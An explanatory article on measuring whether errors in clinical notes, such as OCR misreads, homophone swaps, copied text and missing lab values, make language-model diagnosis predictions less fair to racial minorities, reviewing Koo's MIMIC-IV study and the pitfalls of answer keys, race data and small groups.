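# Measuring whether corrupted clinical notes make large language models less fair to racial minorities

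## The question, the basic measures and the main study

Clinical notes are the free-text part of a medical record, where doctors, nurses and other staff write down what a patient complained of, what they found and what they plan to do about it. A single hospital stay can produce dozens of notes and usually ends with a discharge summary, a document of a few pages that describes the stay for whoever treats the patient next. Much of the important information in a record appears only in these notes, such as why a doctor stopped a drug or that the patient lives alone on the fourth floor.

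A large language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that can continue or answer whatever text it receives. Given a patient's notes and an instruction, it can draft a summary, suggest billing codes or predict which illnesses will bring the patient back for care. Hospitals already use these models widely for paperwork. Models now take the patient record as input and also write parts of it, as Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) point out in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*.

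Corruption is any change to a clinical note's text that its author did not intend. A scanner may misread a letter, dictation software may mishear a word, a doctor may paste in last month's note, or a test result may never arrive. Such errors could make a model less fair to racial minorities in use than it appeared in testing. Suppose a hospital tests a model on tidy notes and finds that it detects illness about equally well in Black and White patients. If the errors in the hospital's real notes then make the model miss more illness in Black patients than in White ones, the hospital will not have learned of that disparity from its test.

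### Four kinds of corruption

Optical character recognition (OCR) is the software that turns scanned pages into text, and an OCR error is a character that it misreads. A homophone swap puts a word in place of another that sounds alike, the typical slip of speech recognition. Note duplication is the repetition of text from an earlier note in a later one, usually through copy and paste. With a missing laboratory value, the note lacks a test result that it ought to contain. Here is an invented line from a note in each form:

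| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | History of Crohn's disease of the terminal ileum. Potassium 5.9 today. |
| OCR errors | H1story of Crohn's disease of the terrninal ileum. Potassium 5.9 today. |
| Homophone swap | History of Crohn's disease of the terminal ilium. Potassium 5.9 today. |
| Note duplication | History of Crohn's disease of the terminal ileum. Potassium 4.1 today. History of Crohn's disease of the terminal ileum. Potassium 5.9 today. |
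| Missing laboratory value | History of Crohn's disease of the terminal ileum. Potassium today. |

The ileum is the last part of the small intestine and the ilium is part of the hip bone, so the homophone swap puts a bowel disease in the hip bone. A potassium level of 5.9 is high enough to raise concern about the heart, while 4.1 is normal.

These corruptions differ in how much of a trace they leave. "H1story" is not a word, and a person or a model can usually guess what stood there. "Ilium" passes any spelling check, and only the mention of Crohn's disease gives it away. In the duplicated version every word is correct and was true once; the trouble is that two potassium values now carry the word "today". When a laboratory value is missing, there is nothing on the page to correct at all. (OCR errors can be just as silent when they hit numbers. A 5.9 misread as 3.9 is a perfectly ordinary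 potassium.)

A "clean" note is the note as the hospital stored it, before an evaluator adds any corruption. It may well already contain typing errors and pasted passages, so experiments that start from stored notes measure the effect of adding corruption to an unknown amount that is already there.

### True and false positive rates

A model that predicts illness can miss an illness that is present or flag one that is absent, and evaluators measure these two errors separately. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of cases with the condition that the model correctly flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases without the condition that the model wrongly flags.

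TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 50 come back to hospital with pneumonia. A model predicts pneumonia for 40 of those 50 and for 30 of the other 150. Its TPR is 40/50, or 0.80, and its FPR is 30/150, or 0.20.

Neither rate means much alone, since a model that flags everybody has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1. Corruption is another reason to look at both, because damaged text may simply make a model flag fewer people, which lowers both rates. Whether that counts as harm depends on how serious a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which will differ between pneumonia and a mild skin complaint.

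### Three questions that look like one

The worry about race is whether corruption changes a model's accuracy more for one group than for another. Someone who asks whether a model is fair on messy notes could instead be asking whether it already does worse for one group on clean notes. This is measured by the gap, which is the difference between two groups in the same rate on the same version of the notes. They could also be asking whether corruption makes the model less accurate overall, with all patients pooled.

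In a made-up example, the same model has a TPR of 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B on clean notes at two hospitals, X and Y. The notes at both hospitals then get worse.

| Notes | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, both hospitals | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Corrupted, hospital X | 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Corrupted, hospital Y | 0.75 | 0.58 | −0.17 |

A group's corruption effect is its rate on corrupted notes minus its rate on the clean versions of the same notes. At hospital X the effect is −0.05 for both groups. The model is unfair to group B there, and corruption does damage, but corruption does not add to the unfairness. At hospital Y the effect is −0.05 for group A and −0.12 for group B, and the difference in effects is −0.07:

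Difference in effects = (B corrupted − B clean) − (A corrupted − A clean)

Subtracting the clean gap from the corrupted gap (−0.17 minus −0.10) gives the same number. The signs reverse for the FPR, because a higher FPR is worse.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better scanners might remove the extra gap of 0.07 at hospital Y, but they would not reduce the gap of 0.10 that group B suffers at both hospitals. Corruption could also shrink a gap by hurting the better-served group more, which would not be an improvement.

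### Koo's experiment

Koo (2025) is the study that comes closest to measuring all this for race. The paper, *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, was written for a workshop on AI in health at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its appendix contains results for every racial group under every kind of corruption, which is rare, so readers can check the conclusions against the numbers.

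Koo used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one hospital in Boston, and selected 8,000 patients with at least two visits. The model receives a patient's summaries up to some point and must predict the diagnoses that the hospital will record at the next visit. Each patient needs at least two visits because the next visit, which has already happened, supplies the correct answers. Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* that this is hard because nothing from the coming visit is available, including symptoms and test results, and because several diagnoses can be correct at once. Forecasting diagnoses in this way differs from medical coding, which assigns codes to a stay that a doctor has already written up.

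Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has thousands of them. Koo grouped these codes into 46 broader categories, such as "Heart Diseases" or "Respiratory Infections", under 17 headings that mostly follow the systems of the body. The model is instructed to act as an experienced intensive-care doctor, briefly describe how the patient's health has developed, choose the relevant headings and then choose categories within each. Along with the summaries, it receives what the instruction calls basic demographic information.

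Koo made the predictions with two models, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, without training either on the hospital's records. Both ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word, so that their output varied as little as possible between runs. Each model processed the clean notes and then four corrupted versions, each with a single kind of corruption. The method and amount of corruption affect what the results can mean, but they were the same for every racial group. The experiment therefore measures susceptibility, which is how much a model's errors on a group's notes change under a given amount of corruption, and not exposure, which is how often and how badly a group's real notes are corrupted.

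The patients divide up like this:

| Group, as Koo labels it | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | 71.8% |
| Black | 1,153 | 14.4% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 381 | 4.8% |
| Other | 263 | 3.3% |
| Asian | 240 | 3.0% |
| Unknown | 221 | 2.8% |

Koo's main score is recall@10, which measures the share of a patient's actual categories at the next visit that were among the model's first ten guesses, averaged over patients. The results for all 8,000 together were very steady.

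| Model | Recall@10, clean notes | Recall@10, range over four corrupted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.4787 | 0.4781 to 0.4808 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3629 | 0.3608 to 0.3636 |

The largest change for either model is 0.21 of a percentage point. Working back from the figures for each race shows that Gemini's recall was slightly higher on three of the four corrupted versions than on the clean notes, and highest on the version with OCR errors. Misread letters are unlikely to help a model predict disease, so shifts of this size are probably noise.

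These results do not establish that the models cope well with damaged notes. Ten random guesses among 46 categories would find about 22% (10/46) of the correct ones on average. GPT-4o-mini found 36%, which is only modestly better, so its score had limited room to fall when the notes were corrupted. Discharge summaries are also repetitive. A patient's heart failure is likely to be mentioned many times, so scattered misspellings may leave the main facts readable. The corruption may also have been mild.

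These scores also aren't comparable with results on exact ICD codes. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5, a much stronger model, access to web search and had it forecast exact codes on MIMIC-IV. Its first ten guesses included 20.29% of the correct codes. This score is lower because the list of possible answers is far longer.

In Koo's tables, White patients unexpectedly had the lowest recall@10 of all six groups on clean notes, with both models. With Gemini, their recall was 0.4698, against 0.5038 for Black patients. This gap may have little to do with how well the models handle the notes. If a patient has fifteen correct categories, ten guesses cannot find them all, so patients with many diagnoses will score low on recall for that reason alone. The figures by age fit this explanation. With Gemini, patients over 60 had lower recall than those aged 18 to 40 (0.4648 against 0.5383), but a much larger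 share of the guesses made for them was right (0.4273 against 0.2958).

A steady average is also weak evidence that corruption affects racial groups equally, so recall has to be compared group by group. Asian patients, for example, make up 3% of the sample. If corruption lowered their recall by five percentage points and did not affect anyone else's, overall recall would drop by 0.15 percentage points, which is within the range that Koo observed.

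### What Koo concluded

Koo looked at minority groups separately and reports that overall performance is stable but "significant variability emerges in minority subgroups and tail diagnoses" (the rarer conditions), which creates a risk of unfairness if hospitals use such models. Koo also argues that the small size of the minority groups does not fully explain why their results vary more, and that something about corrupted notes makes the models less dependable for these patients in particular.

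That claim needs to be tested against an obvious alternative explanation. An average over 240 people varies more than an average over 5,742, whatever the notes contain. Koo's tables include an interval for each group's score, and the claim is plausible only if the intervals for small groups are wider than expected from the groups' sizes alone.

Koo's conclusion also rests on how much scores vary, which does not establish that corruption harms a group. With GPT-4o-mini, recall for the group labelled Other rose from 0.3808 on clean notes to 0.3913 with OCR errors and fell to 0.3736 with homophone swaps. These changes were larger than those for White patients, but they went in both directions. Showing that corruption makes a group worse off would require the difference in corruption's effect between groups, with a margin of error.

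Koo writes that, for rare conditions, corruption further amplifies the disparities affecting under-represented groups. The evidence is a table of GPT-4o-mini's results for single disease categories, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when a model finds most of the true cases without many false alarms. For patients of unknown race, the table gives twelve corrupted values, covering three categories under four corruptions. Seven are below the corresponding clean value and five are above it, and there are no matching rows for White patients, so the table gives the claim little support. The results for patients aged 18 to 40 are more alarming. For cancers of the blood and endocrine system, their score fell from 0.3646 on clean notes to 0.2030 with OCR errors. But few people of that age have such cancers, so a couple of patients could change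 the score a lot.

Koo acknowledges some limits of the work. The data come from a single source; real hospital systems often get further training on local records, which could shift both accuracy and fairness; and several kinds of corruption tend to occur together in real notes. Koo also credits the grouping of diagnoses and the step-by-step instruction with making predictions steadier across patient groups. The problem of group size applies here too, because we can't tell how much subgroup instability a method has removed without knowing how much of it was sampling noise.

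### Newer models

Both of Koo's models are far behind those of December 2026. They were already ageing when Koo posted the paper, five days after Google launched the first of its Gemini 3 models on 18 November 2025. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, so nobody can now rerun that half of the experiment through its public interface. GPT-4o mini still works, but OpenAI will switch it off on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna in its place. Soon nobody will be able to reproduce Koo's exact numbers. Researchers could still repeat the experiment on current models, because the code is public and they can apply for access to MIMIC-IV, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

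Two studies from 2026 address parts of the question. Liu and colleagues took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an older database in the same series, and had seven openly available models write the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers first padded the records, in some cases until the added text made up half the record. Padding with text copied from earlier notes left the main model's summaries about as good as before, which agrees with the small effect of duplication on Koo's overall scores. Padding with summaries written by another AI model lowered quality more. When these filled half the record, the rated accuracy of the output was 0.47 points lower, on a five-point scale, than with the same amount of copied text. This effect is modest, about half the variation between runs, though a related measure of text quality fell for all seven models.

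Liu and colleagues also planted a diagnosis that the record did not support, worded as a possibility. Their main model included it in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The standard quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician who checked a sample of the planted diagnoses judged some to be reasonable possibilities, so those percentages overstate the rate of real error. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a steady overall score, because specific mistakes can occur without changing it.

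The other study, *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), found a much larger drop. It tested seven models on requests about patient records. On average, they succeeded on 62.2% of ordinary requests and 37.9% of requests where the supporting records were missing or did not fit. A Gemini model and a Kimi model scored almost the same on ordinary requests (83.4% and 82.4%) but differed widely on the faulty ones (58.4% and 37.1%), a gap that their ordinary scores did not predict. However, these faults are more severe than a misspelt word, and a model has to detect missing or unsuitable evidence to succeed, so the drop does not show how much OCR errors would affect a current model.

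Neither paper provides evidence about racial differences. Liu and colleagues did not divide their patients by racial group, and *EHR-RobustGym* breaks down its results by model, kind of fault and type of request.

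## Choosing the prediction, the correct answers and the racial groups

Before corrupting the notes, anyone who repeats Koo's experiment on a current model must decide what the model predicts, which answers count as correct and which racial group each patient belongs to. Any of these choices can hide a racial difference in the effect of corruption, and some can create one.

### What the model has to predict

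Corruption does the most harm when the answer appears in only one place in the note. If a patient's latest potassium of 5.9 is misread as 3.9, a model asked for the value will report 3.9, and there may be nothing else in the note to contradict it. The same is true of a drug dose. A misread digit hardly affects a prediction of heart failure, because a discharge summary usually mentions the condition many times.

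In extraction tasks, the model reports a fact that the note contains. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, trained two Llama models to mark 14 symptoms as present, denied or absent in the notes of Covid patients. Even on unaltered text, the models missed a fever that appeared only as 38 °C after the heading "Temp". If a scanner had misread the 38 as 36, no reader could have found the fever. The newer model's average recall for symptoms was 0.84 for White patients and 0.74 for Asian patients, but that comparison used only about 150 patients, 6.5% of them Asian, so the lower figure comes from around ten people.

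Forecasting a diagnosis is often partly a matter of finding it in the notes. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the date of each patient's first diabetes code with the date the notes first mentioned the diagnosis. The dates differed for 44% of the diabetes patients drawn from MIMIC-IV (2,298 of 5,207), and codes often lag behind what doctors have written. A model can then "predict" diabetes by copying it from the last summary. Chaturvedi and colleagues removed the notes that revealed the diagnosis. Koo's task has no such filter, since the model must forecast everything the hospital will code at the next visit, including old conditions. That makes the task easier and gives the model more repeated information to use, so corruption will seem less harmful than it would if the model had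 to predict a new illness.

An evaluator can vary the amount of repetition. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used BERT, an older language model, to predict the same 28 diagnosis labels from all of a patient's notes and then from only the first note of the stay. It found gaps in recall between ethnic groups on both of these tasks and one other, without any added corruption. Corrupting the notes in both versions would show how much the repetition protects a model.

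The effect of an error in the notes is harder to predict when the model recommends care. A recommendation may depend on one allergy or one kidney value, so that a single error can reverse it, or it may depend on the patient's overall condition. It is even harder to know which recommendation was correct. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found doctors are less likely to give Black patients painkillers for acute pain in the emergency department. If the evaluator takes the doctor's decision as the correct answer, a model that recommends withholding pain relief from Black patients will score well.

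Extraction is a better first test of corruption than forecasting because harmful effects are easier to detect. If a model's forecasting score stays steady when notes are corrupted, a hospital can learn little from that about whether the model will get a dose right.

### Billing codes as the answer key

Koo takes the correct answers from billing codes, which already exist for every patient. Zhang and colleagues do the same for 56 of their 57 tasks; the other is predicting death in hospital. A billing code records that somebody diagnosed a condition and the hospital charged for it. If doctors diagnose kidney disease less often in one group than in another that is equally ill, the patients they miss are wrongly labeled as healthy.

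Unequal testing is one way this can happen. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) compared about 338,000 admissions of White patients in MIMIC-IV with about 80,000 of Black patients, and found that Black patients were significantly less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. They acknowledge that this does not prove doctors tested Black patients too little, because the two groups may have come in with different medical problems. However, *The Data Artifacts Glossary* (2025), a catalogue of known biases in health data, lists glucose as a test that Black and Hispanic patients in MIMIC-IV received more often. An evaluator therefore has to consider underdiagnosis separately for each condition.

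Chang and colleagues worry mainly about models that learn from incorrect answers. Koo's models were never trained on the hospital's codes, so errors in those codes can only affect the scoring in that experiment, but they can still make the results misleading. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have kidney disease. In each group, the model flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so it is equally good for both. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 ill patients in group A but only 150 in group B.

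| Group and answer key | Flagged, with a code | Flagged, without a code | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B, the 50 overlooked patients are typical | 120 of 150 | 120 of 850 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| B, the 50 overlooked patients are hard to spot | 140 of 150 | 100 of 850 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

In the middle row, the model flags 40 of the 50 overlooked patients, and each of these correct flags counts as a false alarm. The last row is probably more realistic, because patients whom doctors overlook tend to have notes with few hints of the disease. There the model flags only 20 of the 50. Group B now appears to have a much higher TPR than group A, though the model is equally good for both.

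Corruption makes the problem worse. Suppose OCR errors destroy the only hint in some of those thin notes, and the model stops flagging 10 of the 20 overlooked patients it had caught. Its true TPR for group B falls from 0.80 to 0.75, but its measured TPR stays at 0.93, and its measured FPR drops from 100/850 to 90/850, which looks like an improvement. Subtracting clean from corrupted scores does not remove the problem, even though both use the same answer key.

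Clinicians can find some uncoded illness by reading the charts, but they don't always agree. Three experts labelled symptoms for Thakkar and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were looking for symptoms stated in the text, which is easier than judging whether a patient had an undiagnosed disease. Reading the charts also can't recover the result of a test that nobody ordered.

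Reviewing the charts of 8,000 patients would also take far too long. It would be faster to keep the codes for everybody and have clinicians review a random sample from each racial group, including patients without the code, to estimate how many cases the codes miss. The reviewers should see the clean notes but not the race field. Death in hospital is another option, since it doesn't depend on anyone having ordered a test, but it covers only one outcome.

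### Koo's label grouping

Koo's answer key also has a problem with how it groups diagnoses, which is unrelated to doctors. Its 46 categories come from merging 295 categories in Clinical Classifications Software, a scheme from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) that groups about 12,000 diagnosis codes. The merged list in the paper's appendix, which has 47 groups by count, puts several diagnoses where no doctor would look for them.

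| Diagnosis | Group in Koo's appendix | A more natural group from the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures of the arm, leg or skull | Neonatal Trauma and Injury | Physical Trauma and Injuries |
| Hip fracture | Congenital Anomalies | Physical Trauma and Injuries |
| Osteoarthritis | Postpartum and Puerperal Complications | Skeletal and Acquired Musculoskeletal Disorders |
| Dementia and delirium | Other Conditions and Events | Mood; Anxiety; and Cognitive Disorders |

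The instruction gives the model the names of the groups but not their contents. If a model predicts that a 70-year-old man will return with osteoarthritis of the knee, it should pick the musculoskeletal group. Under the printed list, however, the correct answer is complications of childbirth, so the model's choice counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

One of Koo's results suggests that the slips affected the scoring and not only the appendix. For patients aged 18 to 40, GPT-4o-mini's precision-recall score for the postpartum group is 0.0335 on clean notes and either 0.0335 or 0.0334 under every corruption, while the scores for two cancer groups in the same table vary widely. If a model never names a category, this score equals the share of patients who have it, here about 37 of 1,108. One would expect this pattern if the postpartum group actually contained arthritis, but also if it contained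 real postpartum complications that the model never predicted, so the mapping file is worth checking before reusing Koo's code.

If the scoring did use the printed list, the misfiling lowered some racial groups' scores more than others'. Osteoarthritis was the most common main diagnosis for US hospital stays among people aged 45 to 84 in 2010, according to AHRQ, so a racial group with a larger share of older people would lose more points. Koo reports that injuries were comparatively frequent among patients of unknown race, who would presumably have more of the misfiled fractures. Misfiling also hides part of the effect of corruption, because a prediction that is always marked wrong cannot get worse. If a tenth of a group's cases are misfiled and corruption lowers the TPR by 0.10 among the rest, the measured drop for the whole group is 0.09.

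Even a flawless grouping has a price. Koo ran GPT-4o-mini with coarser and finer labels, on clean notes and on notes with OCR errors:

| Labels | Recall@10, clean | Recall@10, OCR errors |
|---|---|---|
| 17 headings | 0.9874 | 0.9870 |
| 46 merged categories | 0.3629 | 0.3623 |
| Categories without the merging | 0.1085 | 0.0957 |

Koo presents these figures as evidence for merging, since it more than triples recall. But merging also almost eliminates the measured effect of OCR errors, which reduce recall by 12% without it. If leukaemia and thyroid cancer belong to the same group, for example, confusing them doesn't lower the model's recall. The paper gives no intervals, so some of the 12% drop may be noise. It is still about twenty times the drop with merged labels, which makes it the strongest sign in the paper that corruption does damage. Recall for patients of unknown race fell less than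 the average, from 0.1016 to 0.0942. The paper doesn't report how recall changed for Black and Asian patients on these finer labels.

### Who recorded the patient's race

MIMIC-IV stores race and ethnicity in one field, with 33 different values. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) merged these into five groups by the first word of each value, and Koo used six groups. Because there is only one field, a patient who is both Black and Hispanic may be counted as only one of them.

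Hospitals fill in such fields by asking the patient or, less reliably, by letting a clerk judge from appearance. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of health records with what patients said about themselves. The records correctly identified only 70.9% of the people who called themselves Black, and wrongly listed 1.2% of everyone else as Black. At those rates, a hospital with 150 Black patients in every 1,000 would record about 106 of them as Black and 44 as something else, and would also record about 10 other patients as Black. Random errors like these make racial differences look smaller than they are. If everyone else were White and the errors fell at random, hospital Y's difference in effects of −0.07 would appear as about −0.06.

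The accuracy of recorded race varies widely. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (2023) found that recorded race disagreed with self-report for 13% of 117 patients at an academic hospital. Records often fail to show that a patient is of mixed race. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (2025), families placed 26.8% of 561 children in two or more groups, but the records did so for only 11.6%. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (2023) found that accuracy differed widely between Florida hospitals, and it warns against using a state's accuracy to estimate any one hospital's. An evaluator would therefore do best to survey a sample of patients at the hospital that plans to use the model.

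In Koo's data, "Unknown" means that the hospital didn't obtain the patient's race or that the entry is missing, so it isn't a racial group. Race may go unrecorded more often when someone arrives badly hurt, which would fit the high share of injuries among these patients. If a model does poorly on them, the cause may be hurried notes or unusual emergencies. Unknown is the only race category shown when Koo breaks results down by single disease or compares versions of the method, so we can't use those results to tell whether corruption harms a racial minority.

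"Other" is little better, because its meaning varies between studies. Koo uses it for people outside the listed categories, while Thakkar and colleagues include people who declined to answer. A high error rate under "Other" is a reason to check who the category includes, but it isn't a finding about any community and can't be compared across studies.

### Small groups, large groups and overlaps

Merging small groups gives steadier averages but hides differences among them. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested risk scores on 418,000 emergency visits, using 26 finer racial groups. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the differences within a broad category were often greater than those between broad categories. If corrupted notes made predictions worse for Chinese patients but not for Indian patients, an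 "Asian" average could hide the harm.

Splitting patients into finer groups soon leaves too few in each, though. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) used records with 8 different answers on race and 48 on ethnicity, but still had too few patients to split each racial group by Hispanic ethnicity. Splitting by age and sex as well makes the groups even smaller. Koo reports results by race, by age and by sex, but never in combination. If every race had the same mix of ages and sexes, the 240 Asian patients would include about 17 women aged 18 to 40.

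The evaluation needs to account for age, because an effect of age could be mistaken for an effect of race. If corruption mostly affects predictions for young adults and one racial group is younger than the others, that group will seem more susceptible. To prevent this, the evaluator can compare racial groups within the same age band or reweight the patients so that every group has the same age mix.

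A program can also search for badly served groups without starting from race. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), such a search on chest X-rays found groups with TPRs from 0.10 to 0.98, wider gaps than those between the recorded patient categories. The group with the highest TPR had a specificity of 0.017, so the model flagged nearly every healthy person in it. A program that tries many groupings will find some that look badly served by chance, so the evaluator should confirm the results on new patients.

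### Race in the prompt and in the note

A model can infer a patient's race from clinical notes even after the race field is deleted. Adam and colleagues took nursing notes from a hospital in Boston and one in New York, removed words such as "Black" and "Caucasian", and trained models to tell Black patients from White ones. Given one patient of each race, the best model ranked the pair correctly 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% for guessing. A panel of 42 physicians could not accurately tell patients' race from the same redacted notes.

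Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease. Others came from how nurses wrote. Mentions of bruising and redness pointed to a White patient, though there is no clinical reason for nurses to note them less often in Black patients. In one case, adding that a patient's mother was "loving and caring" changed the model's prediction from Black to White. These models were trained to detect race, so the result does not establish that a language model uses race when it predicts a diagnosis. But a simulation in the same paper showed that models trained on the redacted notes can still reproduce biased treatment decisions. The differences in writing also suggest how corruption could hurt one group more. If nurses record a symptom less often for that group, a model has fewer other mentions to rely on when one is garbled.

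Koo doesn't list the demographic fields in the prompt, so it is unclear whether they included race. Removing them lowered GPT-4o-mini's recall on clean notes from 0.3629 to 0.3425, about ten times the largest change that any corruption caused. Age probably accounts for much of this drop. An evaluator should list the fields and test every version of the notes with and without race.

### The count to make first

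Before corrupting anything, the evaluator should count the patients in each group and, for each diagnosis, how many of them have it. The TPR depends only on the patients who have it. Koo's patients average 9 diagnoses across 46 categories, so a typical category applies to about one patient in five, but many are far rarer. This is roughly what Koo's sample would offer for a common and a less common condition, if every group had it equally often:

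| Group | Patients | Cases at 20% | Cases at 5% | Change in TPR if one case flips, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | 1,148 | 287 | 0.3 points |
| Black | 1,153 | 231 | 58 | 1.7 points |
| Hispanic/Latino | 381 | 76 | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Other | 263 | 53 | 13 | 7.7 points |
| Asian | 240 | 48 | 12 | 8.3 points |
| Unknown | 221 | 44 | 11 | 9.1 points |

There are 12 cases among Asian patients, so a single misread word that changes one prediction moves their TPR by more than eight percentage points. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) kept only groups with at least 300 people, including 30 with the outcome and 30 without. That standard would exclude Koo's three smallest groups altogether and Hispanic patients for the 5% condition, though no minimum is right for every purpose.

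Koo drew the 8,000 patients in the same racial proportions as the full data, and stopped at that number to limit the cost of running the models. Keeping those proportions is a poor use of a limited budget here. An evaluator could run the models on 2,000 White patients instead of 5,742 and use the savings to include every eligible patient from the smaller groups.

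## How often real notes are corrupted, and whose

Koo corrupted every racial group's notes to the same degree. That leaves open how many errors a real hospital's notes contain and whether some groups' notes contain more than others. A hospital has to measure both in its own records, because published error rates range from 0.3 errors per 100 words in dictated notes that a doctor has checked and signed to more than 70 in some automatic transcripts of patients' speech.

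### Counting errors in a sample of notes

The evaluator draws a random sample of notes on patients in each racial group, counts the errors of each type and divides by the number of words. Sampling the same number of patients from every group is best, since the smallest sample limits the comparison. The samples should also have the same mix of discharge summaries, clinic notes and other kinds of note. Otherwise, any difference in error rates between kinds of note will look like a difference between racial groups.

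Reviewers counting errors in a note need to compare it with the original source: the recording for dictation, the page image for a scan, or the laboratory's own system for a test result. Otherwise they will miss any error that looks like ordinary text. They also shouldn't see the patient's race.

Because counting errors by hand is slow, Sarwar and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, used a language model called Mixtral. The notes were daily reports that nursing staff typed about residents of 26 aged-care homes in New South Wales. A program split each note at the spaces into tokens, which are roughly words, and Mixtral identified the tokens that contained an error. The error rate is the share of all tokens that contained one. It includes misspellings ("tioleted" for "toileted") and missing spaces, but not grammatical errors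 or correctly spelled wrong words. The average rate was 7.5%, which the paper rounds to 8%.

To check Mixtral, the researchers counted the errors in 136 notes by hand. According to the abstract, Mixtral detected errors correctly in 63% of notes. The results section gives 45%, plus 17% in which Mixtral was wrong about a single token, so the 63% apparently includes both groups. On average, Mixtral's error rate for a note differed from the hand count by about 3 percentage points, which is large relative to the 7.5% rate. Mixtral flagged ordinary medical shorthand such as "ADL" and "RN" as misspelled, and it reported the misspelling "angly" in a note that said "angry".

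A current model would very probably count better, but even a model that is accurate on average can bias a comparison between groups. If it mistakes medical terms for errors, a group with sicker patients and more technical notes will seem to have more corrupted notes. The evaluator should therefore check some notes from every group by hand and correct each group's count separately.

Errors also cluster. In the aged-care notes, the standard deviation of the error rate was 8.2 percentage points, larger than the average, so some notes must have been far worse than others. This makes comparisons expensive. Suppose a hospital takes one note from each of 200 patients per group and finds 7.5 errors per 100 words in group A and 8.5 in group B. If the notes vary as much as the Australian ones did, the standard error of the difference is

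√(8.2²/200 + 8.2²/200) = 0.82

and the 95% interval around the difference of 1.0 runs from −0.6 to 2.6, so there may be no difference at all. With 1,000 patients per group the interval would be 0.3 to 1.7. An interval that treated every word as separate evidence would be much narrower, and wrong.

### Dictation, copying, scanning and AI scribes

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) counted errors in 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two US health systems. They used a method others could repeat: they made new transcripts of the recordings and compared them with three versions of each note.

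| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words, all notes | Errors per 100 words, discharge summaries | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 9.1 | 63.6% |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7.8% |

An experiment that corrupts 7% of words thus imitates an unedited draft. Many doctors now dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves, without a transcriptionist, and the error rates in their notes could fall anywhere between those in the top and bottom rows. These counts are probably a little low, because each of the two people marking errors missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

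Homophone errors were rare, making up 28 of the 8,161 errors in the drafts, or about one for every eight notes. Only one remained in the signed versions. Dropped words (35% of draft errors) and added words (27%) were far more common, and they can be worse. In one draft, the software added a "no", making it appear that a patient with a blocked bile duct had no blockage. None of Koo's four corruptions is of this kind. Rare errors are also hard to compare between groups. If one group's 217 notes had 28 homophone errors and another's had 42, the difference could still be due to chance.

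Copying affects far more text. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote from 2015 to 2020. It counted words as duplicates if they were part of a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. Half of all words (50.1%) were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method misses paraphrases and may count some standard templates as copying.

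Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied how often copied text was wrong in an Oregon intensive care unit whose record system logs where each character in a note came from. Copied text grew from 42% of trainee doctors' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with medication records, orders and scan reports, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Another 58, or about one for every three notes, were statements that had gone out of date, the same problem as in the invented note with two potassium values for "today".

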